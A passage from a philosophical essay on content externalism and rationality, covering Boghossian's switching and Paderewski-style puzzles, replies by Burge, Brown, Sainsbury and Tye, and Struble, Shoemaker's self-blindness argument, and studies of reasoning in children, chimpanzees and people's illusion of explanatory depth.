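Saul Kripke's Paderewski puzzle is the reverse case. The man in the puzzle, whom we can call the concertgoer, thinks that the pianist he heard at a concert can't be the politician he saw at a rally, because he is sure that no politician could be a great musician. So he believes:

1. Paderewski is a great pianist.
2. Paderewski is not a great pianist.

On the *Millian* theory of names (after John Stuart Mill), the concept a name expresses depends only on whom it refers to. So the concertgoer has one concept of Paderewski, and he believes something and its negation. He will also reject the valid inference from "Paderewski is a great pianist" and "Paderewski is a politician" to "Some politician is a great pianist", because he thinks the premises are about different people.

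He can't correct this by reflection. He'd have to read a biography, or see the politician sit down at a piano.

A Fregean can say that the concertgoer has two concepts, since he doubts one thought while accepting the other. But this isn't enough to help an externalist like Burge, because the problem also arises for common nouns. In Boghossian's variant of Loar's "arthrite" example, Paul learns the word "chat" from his French nanny without seeing a cat. He believes that all *chats* have tails. After meeting a Manx cat in England, he also believes that not all cats do. Paul defers to French speakers about "chat" and to English speakers about "cat", so Burge would say that both words express his concept of a cat. If so, Paul contradicts himself, and he can't discover this without finding out what "chat" means.

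### Errors of fact and errors of reasoning

Boghossian thinks these cases show that externalism is at odds with our ordinary judgments about who is rational. He sets out three claims that can't all be true:

1. A rational person can avoid simple contradictions and simple fallacies by reflection alone.
2. Peter can't avoid them by reflection alone.
3. Peter is fully rational.

The second claim follows from externalism if Peter has kept both concepts. The third seems obviously true, because Peter hasn't been careless and his only problem is that he doesn't know where he is.

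Boghossian's case for the first claim relies on the idea that we call people irrational for handling their information badly, not for having too little of it. Suppose scientists removed a woman's brain last night and connected it to a computer that gives her normal experiences. She believes she is in her kitchen. She is wrong, but it would be crazy for her to believe anything else.

A person can have beliefs that can't all be true without being irrational. Before chemists worked out what water is, someone could reasonably have thought that water boils at 100 degrees and that H2O does not. On the traditional view, a rational person avoids *contradictions*, in which one thought is the negation of another. But this view works only if she can recognize contradictions without further information. If she needs a chemist to tell her that two of her thoughts contradict each other, then contradicting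 herself shows only that she is uninformed.

So Boghossian concludes that externalists have to treat Peter's ignorance of his surroundings as a failure of logic. This charge doesn't depend on Peter being able to explicate anything, so Burge can't answer it just by pointing out that people often think well with concepts they can't explain.

### Repairing Peter's argument

One response is to deny that Peter equivocates. In a 1998 paper, Michael Tye held that the new concepts replace the old ones, so that Peter has only one concept of Pavarotti at any time. Line 1 is then about the man on Twin Earth, so the argument is valid but its first premise is false. Boghossian finds this implausible, because when Peter remembers looking out over a lake on Earth, it's natural to say he is thinking about the liquid that was in that lake.

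Burge allows that Peter keeps both concepts, but argues that memory preserves a concept as Peter reasons with it, so "Pavarotti" has the same content throughout the argument. Boghossian says that Jessica Brown and others object that the content would then depend on the order of the premises. Peter would be thinking of the man on Earth throughout if he began with the swim, but of the man on Twin Earth if he began with last night's recital. It would be odd if Peter could change which man he was thinking about just by swapping two premises.

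Robert Stalnaker prefers to add a premise. He imagines a man looking at a harbor where buildings hide parts of two ships. The man sees the bow of an aircraft carrier and the stern of a British ship, takes them for the two ends of one ship, and concludes that there is a British aircraft carrier in the harbor. Stalnaker says we should represent the man as tacitly presupposing that this ship is that one, which makes his argument valid and his mistake a factual one.

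Boghossian doubts that Peter is tacitly presupposing that XYZ is water. The man at the harbor would easily understand if told that these were two ships, whereas Peter would be baffled to hear that the stuff in his glass was "water and not water". Peter might accept that there were two liquids after a long explanation, but that doesn't mean he was presupposing anything about them beforehand. Similarly, a mathematician who publishes an incomplete proof isn't presupposing the missing theorem just because she'd accept it if someone taught it to her.

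Bozickovic points out in *Anti-Individualism and Transparency* that the added premise helps even less in the reverse case. Suppose a building hides the middle of a British aircraft carrier, and an observer takes the carrier's two ends for two ships. She refuses to conclude that there is a British aircraft carrier in the harbor. We can credit her with the premise that this ship is not that one, but she is still rejecting a valid argument, because adding a premise never makes a valid argument invalid.

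Bozickovic considers the reply that failing to draw a conclusion isn't an error. That reply may be enough for the observer at the harbor, but the concertgoer also has two contradictory beliefs, at least on the Millian theory. Giving him the further belief that Paderewski isn't Paderewski would only add another contradiction.

### Excusing the thinker

Mark Sainsbury and Michael Tye accept that Peter equivocates and that the concertgoer contradicts himself. They identify concepts by their origins, whether or not the thinker can tell them apart. *R. M. Sainsbury & Michael Tye's "Seven Puzzles of Thought"* (Zeringue 2012) quotes their own short account of the book, in which they say that the concertgoer may fully grasp his concept of Paderewski and be fully rational, even though his thoughts are contradictory.

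They compare the switched man to someone who hears this argument:

1. All reindeer have four legs.
2. Rudolph is a reindeer.
3. So Rudolph has four legs.

Suppose the speaker uses "Rudolph" for a reindeer in line 2 and for a man in line 3, and the listener doesn't know this. The argument is invalid, but the listener has every reason to think that the name refers to the same individual throughout, so it would be strange if he didn't accept the conclusion. He has made a bad inference, but we can't reasonably blame him for it.

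This is a sensible verdict about the listener, but Boghossian objects that Sainsbury and Tye haven't explained what makes it correct. If Peter is rational because he reasonably believes his two concepts are the same, his rationality depends on a belief about concepts. Most people have no such beliefs, and a small child may not even have the concept of a concept. Peter's belief would also have to be rational, and he presumably inferred it from something. If he could equivocate in that inference too without noticing, he'd need a further belief about *its* concepts, and so on.

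Sainsbury and Tye later replied that Peter only has to *treat* his concepts as the same, not believe that they are. He does this by reasoning with them as he does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar proposal from Mikkel Gerken, who thinks that Peter shows competence in treating his two concepts as one, and that this competence can give him some warrant for his conclusion.

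People sometimes treat things as the same, or as consistent, when they should know better. Boghossian mentions a pundit who said on television that he had been on welfare and food stamps and that nobody had helped him. The pundit treated these claims as consistent, but we don't want to excuse him. Boghossian thinks it begs the question to say that the pundit, unlike Peter, could have noticed his mistake by thinking for a moment. This assumes that a contradiction or an equivocation can be hidden from a thinker who reflects properly, which is the point at issue.

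That seems too quick. Boghossian's argument is supposed to show that externalists can't give the right verdict about Peter, so they're entitled to assume externalism in reply and show what verdict they can give. They can say that a rational person corrects the mistakes that reflection could reveal, so Peter has an excuse and the pundit doesn't. Externalists then give up the claim that a rational person can avoid every simple fallacy by reflection. But they keep the distinction between mishandling information and lacking it, which was Boghossian's main reason for making the claim.

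### Brown and the Mates cases

Brown also accepts that, if externalism is true, rational people sometimes make simple errors of reasoning. According to a review of her book *Anti-Individualism and Knowledge*, she separates the ability to know that thoughts of a certain *form* have certain logical properties (for example, that nothing of the form "P and not P" can be true) from the ability to know which form one's own thoughts have. Peter lacks only the second. He would do as well as anyone on a logic exam, but he can't tell that his argument lacks the valid form it appears to have.

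Brown also thinks that we have independent reasons to reject such a demanding picture of ourselves. Arico (2006), in *Anti-Individualism and Rationality*, reports her claim that Boghossian's notion of rationality doesn't fit modern experimental findings. There is plenty of evidence that people make elementary mistakes in logic, but they can often see what went wrong when someone explains the puzzle again. Peter couldn't see his mistake without learning something new about the world. So the experiments are better evidence of how often people are careless than of whether a careful thinker could be in his position. Brown answers that question better when she argues, as Whiting notes, that people can't be blamed for logical mistakes that depend on their surroundings.

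Her other argument is that transparency is self-defeating. It uses *Mates cases*, named after the philosopher Benson Mates, who observed that people can doubt whether even very close synonyms mean the same thing. We can reconstruct the argument with two gardeners, Ann and Beth, who both know the words "gorse" and "furze" well. Ann takes it for granted that gorse is furze, but Beth isn't sure.

One of the gardeners is a counterexample whether or not the two words express the same concept. If they do, Beth has one concept and can't tell that it is one, so transparency of sameness fails. If they don't, Ann has two concepts and can't tell that they are two, so transparency of difference fails.

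The argument assumes that each word expresses the same concept for both gardeners. Arico rejects this assumption for the contents that matter to rationality. He distinguishes social content from psychological content, much as Loar does. The words have the same social content for Ann and Beth, but Ann has one psychological content and Beth has two. Each can then tell how many she has.

Arico's reply preserves transparency but makes it less useful as an argument against externalism. An externalist can agree that psychological content is transparent and say that her theory was about the content that Ann and Beth share. She and Boghossian would still disagree about which kind of content we should use to judge people's reasoning, but Gertler and Burge have the same disagreement about the arthritis patient.

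According to another review of *Anti-Individualism and Knowledge*, Brown argues that externalists who follow Frege can't accept transparency of difference, and that giving it up undercuts their motive for following him. *What Motivates Fregean Anti-Individualism?* (2017) objects that this was the motive of traditional Fregeans, and that modern Fregeans can have others.

### Evidence that something is abnormal

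Luca Struble, a student of Burge's, tries to keep as much of transparency as externalism allows. *Common-Sense Rationalism about Univocal Reasoning* (Struble 2012) says that content is *translucent*, meaning that a rational thinker can avoid equivocation by reasoning alone in any *normal* situation. Transparency would require this in every situation.

Struble imagines tiggers, a species that looks and behaves exactly like tigers. If tiggers replaced all the tigers around someone without her noticing, she might come to have thoughts about both species and mix them up. Her reason has still done its job, which is to connect thoughts that are *supposed* to have the same content. Whether they actually do also depends on the world. A thinker can use reason to respond to evidence that something is abnormal, but without such evidence, she can equivocate and still be rational.

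This view is easier to assess in a case without secret replacements. *Agent-Relative Fallacies* (2010) points out that people can move between linguistic communities without realizing it, and mentions the word "billion". In traditional British usage a billion was a million million, but it now usually means a thousand million, as it does in America. Suppose Margaret learned at an English school in the 1950s that a light-year is about six billion miles. This morning she reads in the newspaper that Neptune is about three billion miles from the Sun. She reasons:

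1. A light-year is about six billion *(million million)* miles.
2. Neptune is about three billion *(thousand million)* miles from the Sun.
3. So Neptune is about half a light-year from the Sun.

In fact, light gets from the Sun to Neptune in about four hours. But if Margaret has never heard that the word changed, and knows nothing else about Neptune, her conclusion is reasonable. If she instead remembers that radio signals from the Voyager 2 spacecraft took about four hours to reach Earth from Neptune, and that radio waves travel at the speed of light, she has evidence that something has gone wrong. She may not know what, but it would be irrational to go on believing that Neptune is half a light-year away.

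That seems like the right verdict in both versions of the story. Struble's view is less convincing about how often reason can protect us from equivocation. Struble says that this kind of equivocation requires very abnormal mistakes. Boghossian thinks that if Burge is right about the influence of linguistic communities, we pick up pairs of easily confused concepts all the time, as we drift between groups that use words differently. Struble could call all such cases abnormal, however common they are. But if "normal" just means that nobody's concepts have changed without her noticing, it isn't surprising that people can avoid equivocation in normal situations.

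### Does Peter respond to content?

On the first-order view, a rational thinker's thoughts respond to the contents of her other thoughts. Peter's thoughts do this up to a point. If he had heard Plácido Domingo yesterday, he wouldn't have concluded that yesterday's singer once swam in Lake Taupo. But he would have drawn the same conclusion whether his two "Pavarotti" thoughts were about one man or two indistinguishable men, so in that respect he is responding only to whether their contents seem the same.

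It doesn't follow that Peter never responds to content. *Content and Self-Knowledge* makes a helpful comparison with perception. Someone can know by looking that she has a dime in her hand, even if she couldn't distinguish it from every possible counterfeit. Likewise, a shopkeeper who sorts dimes from nickels is responding to the coins, although a good enough forgery would fool him. Peter responded to content in the same way for years before he met a case that misled him.

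If a rational thinker's inferences must fit the contents of her thoughts, Peter's reasoning about Pavarotti is not rational. Roy Sorensen and Paulo Faria are willing to accept something like this. They think that being rational, like being moral, can be partly a matter of luck. According to de Sa Pereira (2024), in *The Role of Externalism in Unsafe but Rational Reasoning*, Faria accuses the unlucky reasoner of irrationality, while Sorensen claims only that he is unlucky.

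If Sainsbury, Tye and Struble are right that Peter is rational, then the first-order view needs a small amendment. It should say that a rational thinker has a general ability to respond to content and uses it properly on the evidence she has. Peter and the concertgoer pass this test, but the pundit doesn't.

An internalist may think no amendment is necessary. Boghossian suggests that we could distinguish Peter's thoughts in a narrow, "syntactic" way, which would make his argument about water valid. Peter would then be responding correctly to the only sameness that matters. But internalists can't identify sameness of content with *seeming* sameness, because then nobody could equivocate. A man who laughs at the ham sandwich joke only after a minute's thought was wrong at first about whether "nothing" worked the same way both times. Boghossian grants that transparency is a challenge for every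 theory of concepts.

The claim that two thoughts must share a content is different from the claim that the thinker must know that they do. De Sa Pereira argues that Boghossian overintellectualizes reasoning, since simple creatures make transitive inferences without knowing whether they are using the same concept twice. For example, an animal that has learned that A outranks B, and that B outranks C, may treat A as outranking C. It has to keep track of B, but it doesn't have to think about its own concept of B.

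That helps the first-order view. If every inference had to rest on knowledge that its concepts were the same, that knowledge would involve concepts too, and we would have the regress that Boghossian found in Sainsbury and Tye's account. Some inferences must therefore be rational just because the thinker does not confuse her concepts. Transparency could still be important because a person who can compare her own thoughts can catch some of her mistakes.

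### Would explication reveal the switch?

Suppose Peter explicates his concepts. If, like Oscar, he describes water as the liquid in our lakes and taps plus anything else of the same nature, his description will fit both of his concepts, and he won't notice a difference. Likewise, if he describes Pavarotti as the bearded Italian tenor whose records he collects, his description will fit both men, and he won't notice the problem.

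If Peter could explicate his thoughts more specifically, saying that his memory was about H2O and that the liquid in his glass was XYZ, he would see at once that he had two concepts. But he can't learn these chemical facts by reflection. If he studied chemistry before the switch, reflection will probably lead him to say "H2O" both times, and he'll be wrong about the glass.

Even two correct explications may not be enough for the concertgoer to know that his thoughts share a content. He can say that one Paderewski is the Pole who played the piano at the concert hall and that the other is the Pole who spoke at the rally. Both descriptions pick out the same man, but he cannot infer this from the descriptions alone.

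Margaret can do better than either of them, since she can define a billion exactly. She would say without hesitation that it is a million million, which is what the word meant when she learned it at school but not what it meant in what she read this morning. Her certainty may have kept her from looking it up, as someone less sure might have done.

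## Does correcting one's own reasoning require explicating one's thoughts?

Suppose a neighbor tells Margaret that sunlight reaches Neptune in about four hours. She can't go on believing that Neptune is half a light-year from the Sun, but she wants to know where she went wrong, so she goes back over her reasoning. Her figure for a light-year comes from school, and her figure for Neptune's distance comes from this morning's newspaper. She decides to trust neither figure until she can look them both up.

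Margaret is now thinking about her own beliefs and how good her reasons for them are. Burge calls this *critical reasoning*. The arthritis patient wasn't reasoning critically when he heard the forecast and pruned his roses. So even if simple reasoning doesn't require explication, critical reasoning might.

### Burge's argument

In *Our Entitlement to Self-Knowledge* (1996), Burge argues that critical reasoning depends on self-knowledge. In outline:

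1. A critical reasoner makes judgments about her own beliefs and inferences, and corrects them in light of those judgments.
2. If she weren't entitled to these judgments, the review would give her no additional rational control over her thinking.
3. Critical reasoning does give her additional rational control.
4. So she is entitled to at least some judgments about her own beliefs and inferences.

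The second premise seems right. If Margaret could only guess what she believed, she might try to correct a belief she never had and leave her real mistake in place.

An *entitlement*, in Burge's sense, is a warrant that a person can have without being able to explain or even understand it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement*, one reason for believing in such warrants is that they allow young children and animals to know things. A toddler can be entitled to believe that there's a ball in front of her because her eyesight is good, though she couldn't defend that belief. Likewise, Margaret doesn't have to prove that she knows her own mind.

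It's less clear where the entitlement comes from. Burge thinks it comes partly from the role these judgments play in critical reasoning. As Parent reports, Christopher Peacocke has asked whether we are entitled to the judgments because critical reasoning requires them, or whether critical reasoning can use them because we are already entitled to them. Peacocke's question is a good one, since an auditor's need for accurate receipts doesn't make the receipts accurate. But the argument above holds either way, because its conclusion is only that critical reasoners *have* the entitlement.

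According to *Burge on our privileged access to the external world*, Burge also makes a stronger claim about self-knowledge, that introspective judgments can play their part in critical reasoning only if they are immune to brute error. A *brute error* is a mistake that someone makes through bad luck while all her faculties are working properly, as when a hidden mirror makes a vase seem to be somewhere it isn't. The argument doesn't seem to need this immunity, since a proofreader improves a manuscript even if a trick of the light occasionally makes her misread a word.

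### The juror who can't stop believing

Burge thinks that critical reasoners need a special kind of self-knowledge that doesn't rest on observing themselves. He imagines a juror who knows he believes the defendant is guilty. The juror realizes that his evidence is very weak and that he ought to suspend judgment, but he finds that he still has the belief, so he has to look for some *means* of getting rid of it. Burge says this isn't critical reasoning, because the juror is treating his belief as an object he has come across and not as part of his own point of view.

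Gertler, in *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency*, agrees that something is wrong with this juror but disagrees about what it is. In her version, he gets rid of his belief in the defendant's guilt by repeatedly picturing the defendant asleep in bed at the time of the crime. A second juror simply stops believing the defendant is guilty when she sees how weak the evidence is. Gertler compares the first juror to a Marine corporal learning to use a prosthetic arm. To bend the arm, the corporal has to think about flexing a biceps he no longer has. Before his injury, he would have just raised his arm to salute. He still has the same reason to salute, but while he is learning he can act on it only indirectly.

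If Gertler is right, critical reasoning requires that a thinker's reasons can change her beliefs directly, and it doesn't matter how she found out what she believes. Suppose a woman always hurries to reach the library by five, and her sister points this out. The woman realizes she has been assuming it closes then, remembers that it now stays open until eight, and stops hurrying. She learned of her belief from her own behavior, as anyone else might have, but she corrected it as directly as the second juror did.

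### Knowing which thought it is

To review her beliefs, someone needs to know which beliefs she has, and usually which of them she holds because of which others. Margaret knows both.

She doesn't need to explicate the beliefs as well. When the doctor corrects him, Burge's patient might think, "I believed that I had arthritis in my thigh because the pain was like the pain in my ankle, and that isn't a good enough reason." This is perfectly good critical reasoning, since he identifies a belief, finds his reason for it, and judges that the reason is too weak. He can do this before he has any idea whether a pulled muscle counts as arthritis.

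A defender of the explicatory requirement can reply that the patient needed a doctor to correct him, and that he could have caught the mistake himself if he had been able to explicate his concept. That's true, and a person is unlikely to catch some other mistakes without an explication. Leibniz could have gone over his beliefs about 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … at length without giving up his answer of 1/2, because he lacked a clear account of what it is for a series to have a sum.

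In *The Space of Reasons as Self-Consciousness*, Marcus gives a smaller example of the same sort. Someone who knows she has arthritis, but doesn't know that it is a disease of the joints, might say "no" when asked whether she has joint pain. She doesn't notice that two of her beliefs conflict because she understands the concept of arthritis poorly.

So being able to explicate a concept helps a critical reasoner find more of her mistakes. But many mistakes have nothing to do with understanding. Marcus also describes Bob, who is making a frittata for a neighborhood potluck when his boss calls and orders him to fly to Duluth that day. Bob is furious about missing the potluck, but he spends another minute trying to get a bit of eggshell out of the bowl before it occurs to him that there's no point in finishing the frittata. Bob may be able to explain exactly what a frittata is, but that wouldn't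 have saved him any time, because his mistake was failing to put together two things he knew.

In his later work, Burge says that critical reasoning involves a kind of self-understanding as well as self-knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, part of what he means is understanding particular thoughts as one has them. Self-understanding may sound closer to explication than self-knowledge does, but this part of it seems more like following a sentence than defining the words in it.

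### Could a rational person be self-blind?

Sydney Shoemaker gives a different argument for connecting rationality with self-knowledge. He calls a person *self-blind* if she has the concept of belief and is as intelligent and rational as anyone else, but can learn what she believes only as other people can, by observing what she says and does. He argues that nobody could be self-blind.

Parrott (2017), in *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge*, explains the argument using Shoemaker's character George, who is supposed to be self-blind. All George's evidence about the weather might indicate that it's raining, while all the evidence of his behavior indicates that he doesn't believe it is (perhaps he has left his umbrella at home). It would then seem reasonable for him to announce, "It's raining, but I don't believe that it's raining." But George is rational, so he can see that something is wrong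 with saying this, as G. E. Moore pointed out.

George also understands what belief is. So if someone asks him whether he believes that it's raining, he'll realize that he should say "yes" if he would say "yes" when asked whether it *is* raining. He'll even say "I believe my keys are in the office" when he has only a hunch and wants to sound cautious. He'll talk about his beliefs just as everyone else does, and since nothing will show that he is self-blind, Shoemaker concludes that he isn't.

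George moves from what he takes to be true to what he says he believes, which looks like an ordinary way of knowing one's own mind. He isn't pretending, so the case shows more than how well he could hide his condition.

It also requires no explication. If someone asks Burge's patient whether he believes he has arthritis, he only has to consider whether he has it. He'll answer correctly, even though he'd explain poorly what arthritis is.

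Shoemaker draws a further conclusion, that a belief and a person's knowledge of it can't be entirely separate things. His reasoning, as Parrott reconstructs it, is:

1. If beliefs and our beliefs about them were wholly distinct, self-blindness would be possible.
2. Self-blindness isn't possible.
3. So they aren't wholly distinct.

Shoemaker supports the first premise by comparing beliefs with trees and mountains, which could exist even if no creature were able to perceive them. Parrott accepts the second premise but rejects the first. Two properties can be independent of each other even if a certain kind of thing can't have one without the other. For example, a bachelor can't be tall without being unmarried, but that is because of what a bachelor is, not because of what tallness is. Similarly, a rational person with the concept of belief may need direct access to her beliefs because of what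 it is to be rational, not because of what beliefs are.

According to David Armstrong, as Gertler describes his view, we know our own minds through a self-scanning process in the brain. Armstrong could say that nobody counts as rational unless her scanner works reasonably well, even though the scanner would still be separate from the beliefs it scans.

Parrott's own explanation starts from the way a rational person's beliefs respond to her reasons. Suppose a man notices that he keeps checking his locks and looking over his shoulder, and concludes that he must believe his neighborhood is unsafe. His nervous habits are good evidence that he *has* this belief, but they aren't evidence that the neighborhood *is* unsafe. If he always learned of his beliefs this way, he could never take it for granted that they reflected his reasons. He can learn of a few beliefs this way, as the woman hurrying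 to the library did, and still have a rational person's point of view, but he can't learn of all of them this way.

Separating beliefs from knowledge of them also makes it easier to understand how we can be wrong about what we believe. The neighborhood might gradually become safe, and Parrott might sincerely say so while still fitting extra locks. He says his old belief that the neighborhood is unsafe could survive for quite a while, though it would no longer be rational.

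Even if Shoemaker is right, his argument applies only to people who have the concept of belief. A two-year-old who lacks that concept isn't self-blind, so the argument doesn't imply that she is irrational.

### The argument from blame

We criticize people for being irrational, and not just in the way we might criticize a watch for running slow. The pundit who forgot that welfare was a form of help should have known better. This suggests another argument for access:

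1. People are sometimes to blame for being irrational.
2. A person is to blame only for what is due to her, and not for bad luck.
3. If she can't tell by reflection that she is being irrational, then her irrationality is due to bad luck.
4. So whatever makes a person irrational must be something that she can detect by reflection.

This is intuitively compelling in Peter's case. He can't detect that he has two concepts of Pavarotti, so it would be cruel to blame him.

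But the premises show at most that a person must be able to detect her irrationality when she is to *blame* for it. Some irrationality may be blameless, just as some wrongdoing is. The third premise is also doubtful. A tourist who drives on the right in Britain can't excuse herself by saying that no amount of reflection would have revealed the traffic laws, because she should have looked them up. Perhaps the concertgoer should also have looked up Paderewski before deciding that no politician could play like that.

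A more ambitious objection reverses the argument. If people could always detect their own irrationality by reflection, it would be hard to explain how anyone came to be blameworthy for it. If a person knew that her belief was irrational, it's hard to see how she could go on holding it for what she took to be good reasons. If she didn't know, we'd have to explain how she missed something so accessible.

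The natural answer is that she was lazy. Someone who can add might not bother to sum a long column of figures, even though she could. The objector replies that checking one's beliefs is different, because a person has a great many beliefs and any few of them might conflict. She can let her mind wander over them and hope that a conflict occurs to her, but she'll never definitely be finished.

This reply is strong against the view that reflection must be guaranteed to find every conflict, but weaker against the view that people can often find particular conflicts. The pundit only needed to listen to his own sentence, not survey everything he believed. So blame seems to require that a thinker could have done better, sometimes by reflecting and sometimes by looking things up.

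A thinker can correct her own reasoning without being able to explicate any of her thoughts. A pundit could notice that food stamps are a kind of help without having a theory of help. Someone who says both that her brother is in Paris and that he isn't can detect the contradiction even if she knows almost nothing about Paris.

### Looking for tomatoes

People often drop a belief because they observe something that contradicts it, without first reviewing the belief itself. If they could drop a belief only by first reviewing it, self-knowledge would be necessary for every kind of rational thought.

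In *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively*, Melis and Blakey (2025) describe someone who remembers having tomatoes in the pantry, goes home, and finds none. She stops believing that there are tomatoes there and starts believing that there aren't. She can do this, and go to the store, without thinking about her earlier belief or about how strongly an empty shelf counts against it.

We can change the story so that she does need to think about her belief. Suppose that before she opens the pantry, her husband says, "You're thinking of last week's shopping." He has given her a reason to doubt her reason for believing they have tomatoes, but he hasn't told her that the pantry is empty, and he may have bought tomatoes himself. So she thinks, "I believe we have tomatoes because I remember buying them, but that may have been last week." She is no longer sure whether they have any, and goes to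 look.

Philosophers call the empty shelf an *overriding* defeater, because it supports the opposite belief. Her husband's remark is an *undermining* defeater, because it weakens the support for her belief. In both versions, her beliefs end up fitting her evidence. In the second, this happens because she thinks about her own belief and where it came from. But she doesn't explicate the concept of a tomato in either version, and it wouldn't matter if she thought tomatoes were vegetables.

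Defenders of a more demanding view of reasoning may say that the first version contains hidden self-consciousness. Marcus argues that to draw a conclusion from several premises, a person has to think of them together, and that doing so *is* attributing them to a single self. On his view, the woman at the pantry is ready to say "I believe that we're out of tomatoes", even if she doesn't say it. She probably is, but it's harder to establish that this readiness is what makes her change of mind rational, and not just something else that adults can do.

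### Children and chimpanzees

Young children correct their beliefs before they can say much about them. A small child who sees someone put a toy in a red box, and then finds the box empty, will stop thinking that the toy is there. If we ask her why she changed her mind, she may not understand the question. According to Melis and Blakey, children struggle to give reasons for their beliefs until they are about five or six. They cite an experiment by Rohwer and colleagues in which children under six could seldom justify a correct claim that they didn't know something (21% of their answers were appropriate), while six- and seven-year-olds usually could (81%).

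Children seem to respond to some undermining defeaters before that age. Koenig and colleagues had three- and four-year-olds watch two adults name familiar objects. One adult named them correctly, and the other made mistakes such as calling a shoe a ball. The children who could say which adult had been right and which wrong then preferred the reliable adult's name for an unfamiliar object in 67% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

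Melis and Blakey suggest that a child could learn to distrust someone by repeatedly noticing that what he said turned out to be false. These corrections and the generalization from them are all first-order. If so, children may develop critical reasoning gradually, using abilities they already have. But Melis and Blakey acknowledge that the children in this experiment might only have formed a negative association with the unreliable adult. They also grant that *fully* grasping the thought that a source of evidence is unreliable requires the ability to think about thoughts.

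Chimpanzees present a similar puzzle. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) gave chimpanzees conflicting evidence about where a reward was. The animals kept their first belief when the new evidence was weaker and changed it when the new evidence was stronger. 404 Media reports in *Chimps are capable of human like rational thought breakthrough study finds* that the study included five experiments, each with 15 to 23 animals.

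That is good evidence that chimpanzees are sensitive to the strength of evidence. Schleihauf and colleagues go further and conclude that the chimpanzees were *reflecting*, by representing the evidence and weighing it. The choices alone don't show this, because an animal whose confidence rose and fell with the strength of each clue could make the same choices without thinking about its confidence.

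*Metacognition in nonhuman primates* describes an experiment by O'Madagain and colleagues that tested whether animals recheck their judgments. Each participant looked through the windows of two boxes and chose the one with the larger reward. The experimenters then turned the boxes to show another window, with lenses that could make the rewards look larger or smaller. When the new view conflicted with their choice, apes and five-year-old children peeked in from above before choosing again, but three-year-olds didn't. In a second experiment, a partner pointed to the other box. Children of both ages tended to recheck, while chimpanzees ignored the disagreement.

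The apes may have peeked without asking themselves whether their belief was true. *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* distinguishes asking this from merely noticing that one doesn't know something. Carruthers and Williams, whose view *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* mentions, think that apes monitor feelings such as uncertainty and not their beliefs. A chimpanzee that felt uneasy after the second view would have a motive for peeking even if it had no idea that it had beliefs.

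### One standard or several?

Marcus says he isn't trying to explain everything that people call reasoning. He thinks that reasoning in his sense requires the concepts of implication and incompatibility, and he doubts that border collies have them. But Hurley argues in *Making sense of animals* that an animal can have "islands of practical rationality", meaning reasons for acting that it can use in one setting but not elsewhere. These views may not conflict, since a dog could have good reasons for what it does with sheep and still be unable to see what follows from what.

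Burge thinks that some animals probably have reasons for their perceptual beliefs, though they can't reflect on those reasons. But he also thinks that critical reasoners are responsible for their beliefs in a way that other thinkers aren't, because they can review those beliefs. This fits how we treat people and animals. We might well think that a juror who ignored a witness had neglected a duty, but we don't think this of a chimpanzee that ignores a partner pointing to the right box, though it may lose a grape as a result.

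So "rational" seems to refer to at least two standards. A thinker can meet the first by responding well to her evidence. To meet the second, she must also be able to examine her beliefs and reasons and correct them. Philosophers who reserve the word for the second standard still need a way to describe how a chimpanzee that follows the better clue differs from one that doesn't.

Socrates seems to have held Euthyphro to a stricter standard than either of these by expecting him to say what piety is. That standard may be fair for someone who is prosecuting his father in a case that depends on what piety requires, but it would be strange to apply it to someone looking for tomatoes.

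## Evidence on using a concept and explaining it

In psychologists' experiments, ordinary people seem to use some concepts better than they explain them. Without this evidence, a defender of the explicatory requirement could treat the earlier cases as curiosities, since Burge's patient, the sofa doubter and the baseball novice are invented and Newton was not a typical thinker. Computer scientists have found the opposite problem in language models, which sometimes define a concept correctly and then misapply it.

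It's easy to read too much into the experiments on people, because most of them asked how something works or why someone had made a choice, while the explicatory requirement concerns explaining a concept. Suppose the judge who weighs precautions rules against a railroad. The requirement concerns how she would explain expected utility, but she might explain that badly and still explain well how a train's brakes work and why she ruled as she did. She might also do badly on either of those and well on the other two.

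### How a zipper works

In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people think they understand everyday devices much better than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale for understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. Next, they wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work. They also answered a question that required them to understand the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items than before.

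Rozenblit and Keil called people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand how things work the *illusion of explanatory depth*. They first found it in Yale graduate students, and researchers have since found it in children and experts. The illusion is larger for mechanisms than for facts, such as the names of capital cities, or procedures, such as cooking pasta.

Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, ran three similar experiments with 240, 327 and 264 participants. Each person rated their knowledge of six items, and most then tried to explain one of them before rating all six again. Their ratings fell for the item they had tried to explain and for the others. After trying to explain a zipper, for example, people thought they knew less about how snow forms. In the second and third experiments, some participants copied out a description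 of a room instead of explaining anything. Their ratings also fell, but by less (about half as much in the second experiment). So part of the drop seems to come from answering the same question twice, and a lower rating for zippers doesn't measure how much of her ignorance of zippers someone has just discovered.

The experiments also tested something other than explication. "A fastener with two rows of teeth that a slider joins and separates" is a good explication of *zipper*, and someone could give it without knowing how the slider forces the teeth together. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behavior. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to pair it with her phone, not learn about radio waves. Some of the high first ratings may therefore have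 been reasonable, if participants thought the question was about using zippers. This can't be the full explanation, because Meyers and colleagues told participants in their second experiment to rate their ability to explain the causal chain, and the ratings still fell.

Even so, the illusion gives Burge some support. Many people who have ridden bicycles for years would still draw the chain around both wheels. They decide sensibly when to brake and whether to buy a new bicycle, though their conception of bicycles is wrong about something fairly basic.

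### What a word means

*Overestimation of knowledge about word meanings* (2014) comes closer to testing explication. It found that children and adults overestimate how well they know what words mean, and that young children do so more. A shopper may feel sure she knows how yams differ from sweet potatoes until she tries to explain the difference. Adults judged their knowledge accurately in another task about language, so they weren't overconfident about everything.

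Part of the reason may be that people count others' knowledge as their own. *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* describes four experiments in which people read about unfamiliar natural phenomena. They rated their own understanding higher if they read that scientists understood the phenomenon, even though they were given no explanation of it. This happened only when the scientists' explanation seemed available to them, and not when the scientists were keeping it secret.

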